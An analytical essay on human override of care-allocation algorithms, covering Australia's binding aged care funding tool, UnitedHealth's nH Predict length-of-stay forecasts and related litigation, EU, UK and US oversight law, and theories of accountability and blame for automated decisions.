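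The department told assessment organisations about the restriction on the eve of the launch. In its talking points, it called the change a clarification and argued mainly that the legal rules left no room for a different ongoing level and that it was fairer for people with similar needs to get the same funding whoever assessed them. In case anyone asked how the department could know the algorithm would be right once assessors lost their discretion, staff had also prepared the answer that it was built on more than 22,000 assessments and that assessors still used clinical judgment when they filled in the tool.

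Assessors could not lawfully choose another level, but the law does little to justify this restriction, because the government could have written an exception into the rules.

The 22,000 assessments are also weaker support than they seem. They came from a three-month trial that began in April 2023. The consultancy Taylor Fry reviewed the trial data for the department, mainly to judge whether the data were good enough to build a system that would operate alongside human funding decisions. Its review, one of the released papers, excluded the question of whether the system could replace a human decision-maker. The consultancy also advised that a classification system meant for funding should first run for a time without affecting anyone's funding.

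Taylor Fry also found gaps in the data. Very few people took the memory and thinking tests in the first half of the trial, and the department had to remind assessors to use them. The *Hindustan Times* article warns that the algorithm may underestimate people's cognitive needs. The gaps in the trial data are a good reason to check whether it does, though they don't prove it.

According to the same article, the designers linked answers to levels of support by having experts estimate how much support people with given answers would need. It would have been better to record what services people actually received and whether they did well, but there is no public evidence that anyone did this. The combined judgment of many experts can be steadier than one assessor's, which is some reason to forbid experts to correct an algorithm built from expert judgment. But if the experts all tended to underestimate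 a certain kind of need, the algorithm would repeat that mistake for everyone with that need.

### Why the review figures are not an error rate

An older person who disagrees with their funding level has 28 days to ask the department for a review. According to David Batt's *Aged care assessments from humans not AI*, a page on an opposition politician's website, officials told a Senate hearing that they had received 989 requests in the five months from 1 November 2025. There had been 170 in all of 2024–25 under the previous system. The monthly rate therefore rose from about 14 to almost 200.

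In mid-2026, Aged Care Guide, a consumer website, reported the outcomes of 541 requests for review. The department had upheld 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132. People had withdrawn another 215 requests, and 102 had no legal standing. Reviewers changed or set aside 59% of the 224 decisions they ruled on.

That does not mean the algorithm is wrong 59% of the time, because people ask for a review when they think they have been treated badly, and their cases are not typical. The department cites more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25. If that pace continued, about 83,000 took place in the first five months, and 132 changed decisions would be less than 0.2% of them. That share is not a reliable error rate either, because many people with a wrong level may not know it, may not have the energy to complain, or may still be waiting for an answer.

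Review outcomes may also be a poor measure of how often the algorithm is wrong. If reviewers have to follow the same rules as delegates, they can correct a wrong answer about whether someone can climb stairs, but they would have to uphold a clinically unsuitable level if the answers behind it were accurate. Some of the 132 changes may therefore have corrected assessors' mistakes, while some of the 92 upheld decisions may contain errors by the algorithm. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* reports that the department has itself attributed wrong results to assessors.

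A new programme with new fees would probably have produced more complaints under any system, but a fourteenfold rise in review requests is large enough to be informative. Part of the rise may also result directly from removing the override, because families had no need to request a review when an assessor could correct a level on the spot.

### The dispute in 2026

In April 2026, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, announced an inquiry into automated aged care assessments. The Australian Human Rights Commission supported the inquiry and called for human oversight and accessible reviews (*Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments*, 2026).

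In June, the opposition senator Anne Ruston introduced a bill to restore the override. *Coalition vows to give aged care assessors the power to overrule* (HelloCare, 2026) gives the bill's full name as the Aged Care Amendment (Restoring Human Override for Aged Care Needs Assessments) Bill 2026. The government offered an administrative change instead, which critics thought far too small. *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026) reports that by 2 July the bill had passed the Senate against the votes of the governing Labor party. The aged care minister, Sam Rae, then promised a way for people to intervene in contested decisions. The process announced in July let assessors refer a result they thought wrong to the department and propose a change, but only the department could approve it.

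In a report published on 26 October, the Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. He wrote that a reasonable person would "lack confidence that the system is in fact fair and consistent". According to Orange City Life, a local newspaper, he also doubted that the department understood the legal framework it had created.

The central one of Anderson's ten recommendations was to change the law so that delegates could substitute their own decision when a result was clinically inappropriate or against the older person's interests. He also called for an independent clinical evaluation, better explanations of how to seek a review, stronger audits and a full review of the legislation. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that the department only "noted" the central recommendation and pointed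 to its narrower route for complex cases.

The report is strong on how the department ran the system, but Anderson did not test whether the results were clinically correct or how often they were wrong. One complaint came from the family of a woman with a progressive neurological disease, who faced a wait of 10 to 11 months despite her considerable needs. Socialmag's *Aide à domicile* points out that such a case shows the possible harm but not how common it is.

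The department said it had tested the tool, citing the 2023 trial and the 200,000 later assessments, which had informed changes to the algorithm. Anderson replied that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. The department had tried out the questions, but not the final system in which the answers determined the funding. This helps explain why officials could cite 22,000 trial assessments while critics said there had been no trial.

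He also called the tool a "technological black box". A year earlier, an official had written in an internal email that it was not one, and that independent experts could examine it. Both descriptions can be fair, because experts can easily inspect regression equations, but only if they have them. The department published information about the classification algorithm only on 6 October 2026, and Anderson said it was still unclear whether outsiders could use it to reproduce a result. The department had also failed to carry out two recommendations from the royal commission on Robodebt, an automated scheme that wrongly calculated welfare debts. One was about publishing rules and explaining decisions, and the other was about a body to audit automated decisions.

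The Senate's Community Affairs References Committee had been studying the whole programme since November 2025, and its final report was due on 24 November 2026 (*Support at Home Program*). The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home Program Senate inquiry* (2026) listed flaws in the tool, long waits and the fees people pay among several features that undermine the programme's aims.

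The committee published an interim report instead, with 19 recommendations, and extended its inquiry to November 2027. It wanted the law changed immediately to allow an override at the point of assessment, according to Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026) and Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. Labor senators reserved their position until the final report.

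The committee's version would give staff much more authority than the government's plan. The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027, but the algorithm's result would still be binding in other cases. It has also announced an independent review of both algorithms, due to be published in the first half of 2027. That review could provide the missing evidence on accuracy if it compares the algorithm's levels with independent clinical judgments for a random sample of people.

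### Arkansas and Idaho

In 2016, the US state of Arkansas stopped letting nurses use their judgment to set hours of home care for disabled people in a Medicaid programme. An algorithm instead put each person in a group with a set number of hours, and some people with severe disabilities lost many hours of care. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's supreme court upheld an order blocking the method because the state had probably failed to give the public proper notice of it.

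The Idaho case, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, was about a formula that set budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. In 2016 a federal court found that the state had built the formula from a small part of the records it collected, after discarding the rest as incomplete or unreliable. It held that the resulting budgets were arbitrary and violated the constitutional right to due process, and ordered the state to fix the formula and test it regularly.

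Neither court ruled that a binding score is unlawful in itself. The Arkansas ruling was about how the state adopted its method, an issue similar to the Australian complaint about the lack of consultation. The Idaho ruling was about the formula's reliability, and nobody has yet established that the Australian formula is reliable. Neither ruling binds Australian courts, which would apply different law.

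### The case for a binding score

The best argument for a binding score is that people with the same needs should get the same help, whoever assesses them. Massachusetts practices differed widely in how many listed patients they referred, which strengthens this argument. If Australian assessors varied even half as much, two neighbours with the same disabilities could receive very different funding.

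A binding score, however, guarantees equal treatment only for people with the same recorded answers. Two assessors may record the same person's answers differently, and the algorithm can then produce different scores. How often this happens depends on training and supervision, both of which the Ombudsman found inadequate. UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair* reports that the department had not enforced its contractors' quality controls or checked that all assessors had the required clinical qualifications.

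The *Hindustan Times* article adds that each of the tool's 11 tests has some error, and that these errors compound. That is true for some ways of combining the tests and misleading for others. If a level depends on three yes-or-no answers, and each is right 95% of the time with independent errors, all three are right about 86% of the time. But if an algorithm adds up many scores, errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. The department could find out how much this matters by having two assessors visit the same people separately and comparing the resulting levels.

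Equal treatment also has to be weighed against correct treatment. Let q be the share of levels that are wrong without overrides, h the share of those that assessors would correct, and f the share of right levels that they would change to wrong ones. Overrides reduce the number of wrong levels only if

qh > (1 − q)f.

Suppose assessors would correct half of the wrong levels and wrongly change 5% of the right ones. The table shows what would happen to 100 people.

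| Wrong levels without overrides | Corrected by assessors | Spoiled by assessors | Wrong levels with overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 4.75 | 7.25 |
| 10 | 5 | 4.5 | 9.5 |
| 20 | 10 | 4 | 14 |

With these numbers, overrides are better than a binding score if the algorithm is wrong more than about 9% of the time. Nobody has published q, h or f for the Australian tool. The department therefore had no good basis for assuming that assessors would do more harm than good, and its critics have not shown the opposite. The calculation counts all mistakes equally, although leaving a frail person without enough help is usually worse than giving someone a little too much.

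Cost is another serious reason to limit discretion. Assessors meet the person who needs care but do not pay for it, so they have more reason to raise a level than to lower it. Clinicians in Oregon admitted they sometimes raised scores to get help for patients. More than 390,000 Australians had ongoing packages at the end of June 2026. If assessors moved a tenth of them up one level, it would cost roughly A$200 million to A$800 million a year. That is at most 2% of the A$44 billion aged care budget. But more than 106,000 people were already waiting for their approved level of help, and higher funding for some could mean a longer wait for others.

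A government could control this cost without forbidding every override by setting aside a fixed sum for upward changes, much as the Wisconsin health system reserved a fifth of its places for referrals. The budget may also have had room. One member of parliament said the government had underspent by A$1.4 billion in the last financial year, which the minister attributed to providers' lack of capacity.

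A binding score can also protect assessors from pressure. An insistent daughter can't wear down an assessor who has no power to raise a level, and a quiet man who lives alone does not lose out because he has nobody to argue for him. But some of the pressure will move elsewhere. The daughter can press for a different answer to a question about bathing, and the assessor may be tempted to give it, because that is now the assessor's only way to change the level. There is no evidence here of how often this happens. It would be hard to detect, and it would spoil the data the department needs to improve the algorithm. The daughter can also ask for a review, which takes time and confidence that the man may not have.

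A binding score is defensible when the agency has shown that the score is accurate, that assessors record answers consistently and that people can get an unusual case corrected quickly. In November 2025 the department had shown none of these things. Allowing overrides with a second person's approval would have been a better start, since it keeps most of the consistency and lets someone correct the worst results. The software already prompted assessors for a reason when they overrode a result, and officials planned to monitor how often they did so. After a year, officials could have compared assessors and restricted the right to override if it was producing unfair differences.

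The case for a binding score is even weaker in most care management. People have a strong claim to equal treatment under Support at Home because it distributes public money under national rules. A monthly call list allocates a nurse's time, and a nurse who changes it wrongly can correct the mistake the next month.

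## Rights to override that staff cannot use in practice

Australian assessors lost the right to change a funding level because the government removed it from the rules. Staff can also be unable to use a right that the rules still give them. Their manager may count every departure from the score against them, or give them so many cases that they have no time to find a reason to disagree. They then have only formal authority, and the people who set the targets and caseloads have the real authority.

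The best-documented example is nH Predict, software that forecasts how long an older American will need nursing home care after leaving hospital. Its users do some of the work of care managers, such as planning a patient's return home, but the decision at stake is when an insurer stops paying for a bed. A mistake can do more immediate harm than a missed outreach call, and the insurer saves money when a stay ends early. Most outreach programmes probably put milder pressure on their staff.

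### How the forecast works

In Medicare Advantage, private insurers run Medicare plans with public money. In 2020, the largest of these insurers, UnitedHealth Group, bought naviHealth, the company behind nH Predict. UnitedHealth renamed the business Home & Community Care in 2024, according to the Becker's article *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

In a series for the health news outlet STAT, Ross and Herman (2023) describe a naviHealth care coordinator using the software for a man in his 80s with a broken shoulder, heart failure, kidney disease, diabetes and trouble swallowing. The coordinator typed in the man's diagnoses and chose answers from menus about how much trouble he had eating with a spoon, whether he could read and understand a newspaper, and how much help he needed to get to the toilet. The software compared him with similar patients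 in a database of six million people and, within minutes, estimated a stay of 17 days.

The database records how long earlier patients stayed, which may differ from how long they needed. Obermeyer, who studied the cost-based algorithm described earlier, told the reporters that length of stay also depends on family support, the patient's home and the ability to pay. If many people with broken shoulders left early because they ran out of money, the forecast for the next patient with that injury will be too short.

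According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and similar professionals, may approve more days of coverage but may not refuse them. If a coordinator cannot tell whether a stay still meets Medicare's criteria, a physician called a medical director decides. The forecast helps coordinators choose when to review a stay, but the company says that they set the review dates using their own clinical judgment and that no physician relies on the forecast to deny coverage.

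On paper, a coordinator who thinks 17 days is too short can approve more days herself. Former coordinators told Ross and Herman that in practice they had to ask physicians for extensions, and that the physicians refused most requests. They also said that managers told them to time their reviews so that patients could leave on the exact date forecast. If so, the forecast influenced decisions even when the reviewer was fair, because it determined when somebody asked whether payment should end.

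### The 1% target

Internal documents that Ross and Herman obtained show that in 2022 naviHealth set a target for coordinators to keep patients' stays within 3% of the forecast length. In 2023 it narrowed the target to less than 1%. The target applied to a coordinator's patients as a group, so ten patients with forecasts totalling 100 days could stay no more than 101 days in total.

The company replied that the tool is a guide for patients, families and care providers and does not determine coverage. A spokesperson said the target drew on company-wide data and was one of several performance measures, and that managers did not apply it to individual patients or judge employees on it alone. Amber Lynch, a former coordinator, said managers held her personally to the target. She said the company fired her for missing performance goals, including this one, and for filing documents late.

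A target for a group can leave little room for one long stay, even though shorter stays can offset it. Suppose a coordinator has 27 patients, each with a forecast of 17 days, and their total stay must be within 1% of the total forecast. The forecasts add up to 459 days, so the margin is less than five days. If one patient needs ten more days of intravenous antibiotics, the others must leave more than five days early between them.

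The coordinator would also often miss the 1% target by chance alone. Suppose the forecasts are right on average, but the time each patient needs varies around the forecast with a standard deviation of 8 days, an invented figure. For n independent patients, the standard deviation of the total is 8√n, or about 42 days for 27 patients. Even if every patient stayed exactly as long as they needed, she would exceed the target about 46% of the time. With 300 patients over a year, she would still exceed it about 36% of the time. It takes more than 2,000 patients for the standard deviation to fall to 1% of the total. With any realistic figure in place of the 8 days, a 1% target makes far more sense for a whole company than for one coordinator.

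The documents are good evidence that the target existed, but they do not show how many decisions it changed. Measuring that would require comparing similar patients before and after the company narrowed the target.

### Time, information and blame

The coordinator with the 17-day forecast had 27 patients, and had as many as 40 during one recent week. Each case involved documents and meetings, and supervisors also wanted coordinators to speak with every patient or family. The coordinator told the reporters that doing all of it properly was impossible.

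Disagreeing with a forecast usually takes longer than accepting it. A training document gave coordinators a reply to use if a nursing home thought a patient was unsafe to leave. They were to point out that the forecast compared the patient with similar people, and ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" The company said this was meant to draw out evidence. The question is reasonable and often has a good answer, but a coordinator who agrees with the nursing home has to find that answer herself. If accepting a forecast takes her 3 minutes and challenging it takes 30, each challenge uses the time she would need to accept forecasts for ten other patients.

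She also had little information to challenge it with. NaviHealth had not disclosed the source of its data or the age, race and income of the patients in it. A coordinator who knew her patient was frail could not tell whether the "similar" patients had been just as frail.

The physicians above her may have had the same problem. In 2021, employees complained that physicians were ending coverage for patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics and whom staff had marked as not ready to leave. A supervisor replied that one physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". The company told Ross and Herman that it was unaware of these complaints and that it trains physicians to read the whole file.

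UnitedHealth Group's staffing figures make the complaint plausible. It reports about 1,500 coordinators for continuing stays and 122 medical directors, so if every coordinator had 27 patients, there would be about 330 patients per medical director. These physicians see only the cases that coordinators refer, so their actual load is smaller. But in Aghion and Tirole's model, an overloaded superior tends to accept a better-informed subordinate's proposal. The physicians have both a coordinator's notes and a forecast, and the forecast is much quicker to read.

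Coordinators who extended a stay risked missing the target, but a patient's appeal against a denial could also count against them. Lynch recalled a supervisor telling her that her patients appealed too often.

Some of this evidence comes from a few former employees, most of them anonymous, and people who talk to reporters about a former employer may be unusually unhappy with it. Several, however, found the software helpful for understanding patients' needs and objected only to how managers used it. In November 2023, managers told the staff who reviewed requests for nursing home admission to stop following strict internal rules and use more discretion, which also suggests that managers had more influence than the software over how much staff could decide. The company said an internal review had found that these staff could handle more cases without a physician.

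### What courts have and have not found

Judges have overturned denials in which nH Predict played a part. The tool forecast 16.6 days of care for Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, and her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying on the 17th day. According to records that Ross and Herman obtained, a naviHealth medical director had cited the forecast when saying that she no longer qualified for coverage. A federal judge later called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and ruled that the insurer owed her for more than three weeks of care.

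That is hard to reconcile with the company's statement that physicians do not rely on the forecast. But the case dates from 2019, before UnitedHealth owned naviHealth, and the judge ruled only on one woman's coverage. No court has found that nH Predict decides coverage in general.

In the main lawsuit, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, which began in Minnesota in November 2023, families allege that the company used nH Predict in place of physicians to deny care. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, a post in a newsletter critical of insurers, gives the families' account that Lokken broke his leg and ankle at 91, that the insurer covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and that his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class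 Action Complaint* (2026) admits that his insurance did not cover his care after the denial, but denies the central allegations.

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. Two contract claims survived because the company had told members in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The case is now about whether the company kept that promise.

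On 9 March 2026 Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ordered the company to hand over documents, including papers on how nH Predict works and whether its makers designed it to replace physicians' judgment. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) also covers records of an internal AI review board and of the savings the company expected from buying naviHealth. Elkins refused the families' request for the source code, the underlying data and the medical guidelines.

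The most useful documents for judging whether staff have real authority to override the forecasts may be the evaluation and pay records of coordinators and medical directors, going back to November 2017. These could show whether anyone lost a bonus or a job for missing the 1% target. The source code would show how the software calculates a forecast, but not what happens to employees who depart from it.

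Elkins cited a Senate investigation that found the insurer's denial rate for post-acute care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. She cited it to explain why older documents were relevant, and she did not yet address whether the tool makes coverage decisions. The increase could also have come from naviHealth's staff and rules, which the insurer adopted at the same time as the software.

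Hilton, in *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*, reports that UnitedHealth got an extra month to produce the documents. According to the District Court's *Minute Entry* (2026), Elkins let the company add a new "filed-rate" defence on 1 September. The defence is that courts should not second-guess prices filed with a regulator. It responds to the families' argument in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) that members overpaid for plans that used nH Predict.

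The families also want to represent other members, but the court had not approved a class action by September. In May, the District Court gave them until 31 December 2026 to request one and said the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027 (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). Those dates may have changed, because Elkins asked both sides in September to propose new deadlines.

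### Why 90% is not the error rate

The complaint in the nH Predict case alleges that about 90% of denials were reversed when patients appealed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, this is the source of the 90% error rate that social media posts about the case often attribute to nH Predict.

Let a be the share of denials that patients appeal, p the share of those that reviewers reverse, and u the share of the remaining denials that are wrong. If every reversal is correct and every upheld denial was right, the share of all denials that are wrong is

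ap + (1 − a)u.

If people appeal 0.2% of 100,000 denials, reviewers see 200 cases and reverse 180 of them, or 90%. Nobody has checked the other 99,800, so the share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 0.18%, if all of those were right, to 99.98%, if none were. As with the Australian reviews, the people who appeal are not typical, so the error rate among unappealed denials could be far from 90%.

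The same post gives wider, more informative figures. In 2023 Medicare Advantage insurers denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of these denials, and more than 80% of the appeals succeeded. Insurers or reviewers therefore reversed nearly one denial in ten, and some of the denials that nobody appealed may also have been wrong. Although some reversals may have followed new paperwork, the figures suggest that wrong denials are fairly common. They do not measure the accuracy of nH Predict, because they cover all Medicare Advantage insurers and many kinds of care.

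Appeals of denials are also a poor measure of the software's error, which is the gap between the number of days it predicts and the number the patient needed. A physician can misapply Medicare's criteria to a patient whose forecast was accurate. If the forecast was too short but a coordinator approved more days, there is no denial to appeal. Comparing forecasts with actual stays is unreliable too. If the software predicts 17 days and payment stops on day 17, many patients will leave at about that time, and the forecast will look accurate even if they needed longer.

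### When does the law say that a person decided?

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. The right has exceptions, with stricter limits for health data. Under guidance from EU data protection authorities, an organisation cannot avoid the rule just by having an employee click "approve". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

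In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case where a bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision, but the court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. A German court had found that a low score led to refusal in almost every case. The ruling's reasoning could also apply to a company that supplies risk scores to a clinic, though the court did not say what share of decisions must follow a score to meet this test.

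The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR. It treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging whether there was such involvement must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, which includes predicting someone's health from personal data. The Act allows more automated decisions than the old law, but keeps tight limits on those that use health data.

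Article 14 of the EU's AI Act mainly requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, guard against relying on them too much, and disregard or reverse their output. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. High-risk systems include those that public bodies use to judge eligibility for essential services, so the Act more clearly covers a tool that sets home care funding than one that produces a call list. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but in May the European Parliament and member states agreed to postpone them to December 2027.

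Medicare Advantage rules require insurers to judge medical need from each patient's circumstances and to have a physician or other suitable professional review a denial on medical grounds. CMS told Ross and Herman that a forecast may help predict the length of a stay but cannot alone justify ending the stay. A qualified clinician must reassess the patient first.

PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions* (2026) describes how US states are also regulating insurers' algorithms directly. California requires a licensed clinician to make decisions about medical need and bars insurers' tools from relying only on group data. Arizona requires a medical director to review each medical denial and use independent judgment. Texas bars automated systems from making medical denials, even in part. About half the states have adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI,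 according to Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance*, but the bulletin mostly covers governance.

These state laws do little for patients like Lokken, because federal law overrides most state insurance rules for Medicare Advantage plans. In Congress, Senator Maria Cantwell has proposed a right to timely review by a qualified person (Crowell & Moring, *Proposed AI Governance Framework*, 2026), but the proposal is not law.

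### A nurse with three minutes

Joan, a nurse at an insurer, reviews 60 nursing home stays a week and has three minutes for each. She is allowed to disagree with the forecast length of stay, but her manager expects her patients' total days to stay within 1% of it. She follows the forecast in 58 of the 60 cases. One patient's file has 300 pages, and a therapist's note on page 140 says that he cannot stand up alone. Joan reads only the summary, sees that he has reached his forecast date and recommends ending payment, which is normally what then happens.

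The table applies each law to Joan as if she worked where it was in force. The answers are interpretations, because none of these laws sets a minimum review time or mentions a target like hers.

| Law | In force in December 2026? | Does Joan's review satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, with the SCHUFA ruling | Yes | Probably not. She could change the outcome, but she did not consider all the relevant data, and the outcome draws strongly on the forecast. |
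| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Yes, these provisions since February 2026 | Probably not, though "meaningful" leaves room for argument. |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Not on the postponed timetable | The software might pass because she can reject its forecast. Her employer would probably fail to give her enough support. |
| Medicare Advantage rules | Yes, the rule on individual circumstances since January 2024 | No. A physician must review the denial, and somebody must assess this patient. |
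| California and Arizona laws | Yes, since January 2025 and July 2026, but generally not for Medicare Advantage | No, unless a clinician with the required authority makes a judgment of their own. |
| Texas law | Yes, since September 2025, but generally not for Medicare Advantage | Doubtful. The insurer could argue that the forecast only set the date of the review. |

Joan's high rate of agreement does not by itself show that she cannot use her right to override in practice. With half an hour for each file and no target, she might still agree 58 times because the forecasts were good, and most of these laws would then treat her review quite differently. A better test is whether, among patients with the same forecast, those with a serious problem deep in their files get more days than those without one. If they don't, Joan's review adds little.

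Requiring a physician's signature may only pass the problem to the physician. *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down*, Knight's article for a company that sells software to health plans, describes reviewers who check the complex cases and approve the rest in batches. The system records a name and a time for each approval. A physician who signs Joan's recommendation after three minutes has the authority she lacks, but may know no more about the patient than she does.

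### Can oversight rules make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 policies that call for people to oversee these tools. He concludes from earlier experiments that people are generally bad at it. They often fail to notice when a prediction is wrong, and they override good predictions as well as bad ones. He argues that such policies therefore leave a tool's flaws in place, make it seem safe enough to adopt, and let agencies and suppliers blame front-line staff when something goes wrong.

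Green proposes that an agency justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before adopting it. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

His argument fits Joan's case well. Her employer can truthfully say that a nurse reviews every stay, which may reassure a regulator who never asks about the three minutes. If the patient falls at home, the file has Joan's name on the recommendation but doesn't mention the manager who set the target.

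Evidence from Allegheny County and Colorado suggests that it is too general to say people cannot oversee algorithms. But staff in both places could check the original records, and those in Colorado also had time to discuss each case. The results therefore support giving staff good conditions for oversight, but not a rule that merely requires a person to be present. These results are the kind of evidence Green wants agencies to produce.

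A promise of oversight can create responsibility as well as hide it. Without UnitedHealth's promise to its members, the Lokken families might have had no case left, and the court might never have ordered the company to produce its evaluation and pay records. This answers Green, although the order came more than two years after the families sued.

Defenders of oversight rules can also point out that an organisation may respond to weak oversight by removing staff from the decision, as Australia did with funding levels. Green's proposal avoids this if the organisation can do without the algorithm until it has better evidence. But a care management service with 240 places would still have to choose patients without the algorithm, and doctors' referrals have flaws too.

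Green is right that a law should not accept a person's presence as proof of oversight. An organisation that relies on staff to catch a tool's mistakes should have to show that those staff have the time and records to do it, and that they can disagree with the tool without risking their jobs. For an insurer like Joan's, that means giving her more time on stays that are about to end and not judging her by how closely her patients match the forecast. Green's proposal for public review suits government agencies better than private insurers, but CMS could require the same evidence in its contracts with Medicare Advantage insurers.

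## Who answers for the decision, and to whom

If Joan's patient falls at home, Joan is easy to blame because her name is on the file, but that does not settle whether she, her manager or the insurer should have to answer for the decision. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify their conduct to a forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be a person or an organisation, and the forum can be anyone from a supervisor to a court.

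By this definition, an insurer that publishes its risk formula has not yet accounted for it, because no specific person or body can question the insurer about it. Consulting patients before adopting a score does not count as accountability either, because accountability concerns past actions. The consequences can be informal, and someone other than the forum can impose them. Australia's ombudsman, for example, could only recommend restoring the override, but parliament can legislate to restore it.

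A county care management service may have to account to councillors, courts, auditors, the bodies that license its nurses, and patients' groups. Bovens calls this the problem of many eyes. Each forum judges the service by its own standards, so an auditor may be satisfied that the service filled every place within budget, while a nursing regulator wants to know why nobody phoned a frail patient.

### Cause, duty and liability

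Suppose a clerk types the wrong patient number on a hospital discharge notice, so the notice never reaches the county service. The patient's score stays low, nobody phones her, and she goes back into hospital. The clerk is causally responsible, because the error helped cause the readmission. The patient's care manager has a professional duty to follow up if she hears about the discharge some other way. The county may be legally liable, meaning a court could order it to pay compensation. The service director may be accountable to the county council for how the service handles discharge notices, even if she started the job last week.

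Legal liability is the hardest of these to establish when the alleged failure is that nobody called the patient. In both the United States and Germany, a patient who sues for malpractice generally has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused the injury, as Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*. Suppose a patient's risk of admission was 20% and would have been 12% with a call. If she is admitted, the chance that a call would have prevented it is 8/20, or 40%, assuming that calls never cause admissions. Courts usually ask whether the breach more likely than not caused the harm, so she would probably lose even if the service had been careless.

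Yet for every 100 such patients the service carelessly fails to phone, about eight go into hospital unnecessarily. If the service answered only to courts, it could go on making this mistake for years.

### Many hands

In the clerk's case, someone also designed a form that accepted a wrong number, and someone else decided that checking for missing notices was unnecessary. Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), meaning that so many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them responsible.

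Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, argues that we should still ask which individuals are responsible. He holds people morally responsible for an outcome if what they did or failed to do was one of its causes, and if they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. He rejects the excuse that somebody else would have done it, because everyone could use it in turn and nobody would be responsible. Negligent ignorance is no excuse either. A manager who gives nurses three minutes for each file can be responsible for the patients they miss without knowing which ones, as long as the manager knows they are likely to miss some.

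Compulsion is usually a matter of degree. Joan could read the whole file and fall behind, or read the summary and keep up. She did not set those options, which reduces her responsibility, but she may still have to explain why she never told anyone that three minutes was too short.

Bovens describes four ways for a forum to assign responsibility when many hands contributed to a decision. It can hold the organisation responsible as a whole, start with the person at the top, hold any member responsible for what all of them did, or judge each person by their own contribution. Holding any member responsible is quick but unfair to someone who played a small part, such as a clerk. Judging individual contributions is the fairest method, but a patient's family rarely knows enough to use it. A sensible arrangement is for the family to complain to the organisation, which then has to find out who did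 what. It should not be enough for the organisation to answer that a nurse signed the decision.

Even a careful inquiry may find only small faults that seem out of proportion to the harm. Thompson therefore suggests giving named people "design responsibility", the job of watching how an organisation works and correcting faults before they cause a disaster. If they fail, everyone knows whom to ask. They should be independent and well informed, though the two can conflict because insiders usually know the most. The fictional county service already has some of this. Its programme board checks the threshold, and an outside reviewer examines changes to the model.

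### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes people who take the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. The term compares them to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming them protects the reputation of the system and of the people who designed and ran it.

One of her cases is the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators shut off emergency cooling pumps because they thought the system had too much water. The control room had no direct gauge for the water in an important tank, and the reading the operators used instead was misleading. Managers had also known for weeks about trouble with a clogged pipe. The operators did make the accident worse, but early press reports focused much more on their error than on the control room or the managers.

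Elish chose famous accidents to illustrate the idea, so they cannot show how common it is. But the idea does fit the Australian department, which attributes wrong funding levels to assessors' entries while forbidding assessors to change the levels. Staff can also end up in this position by being helpful. In Saxena and Guha's two-year study of a child welfare agency, caseworkers had to repair decisions and procedures that algorithms had disrupted, and they had little time for this extra work. Such repairs may help families, but they also make the caseworker the obvious person to blame for a fault that gets through.

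### Should accountability match authority?

A common remedy is to make accountability match authority. The argument is that it is unfair to judge people for what they could not control, that a decision right gives its holder control, and that people use their rights better when they have to answer for them. By this reasoning, people should answer for how they use every decision right they hold, and for nothing beyond those rights.

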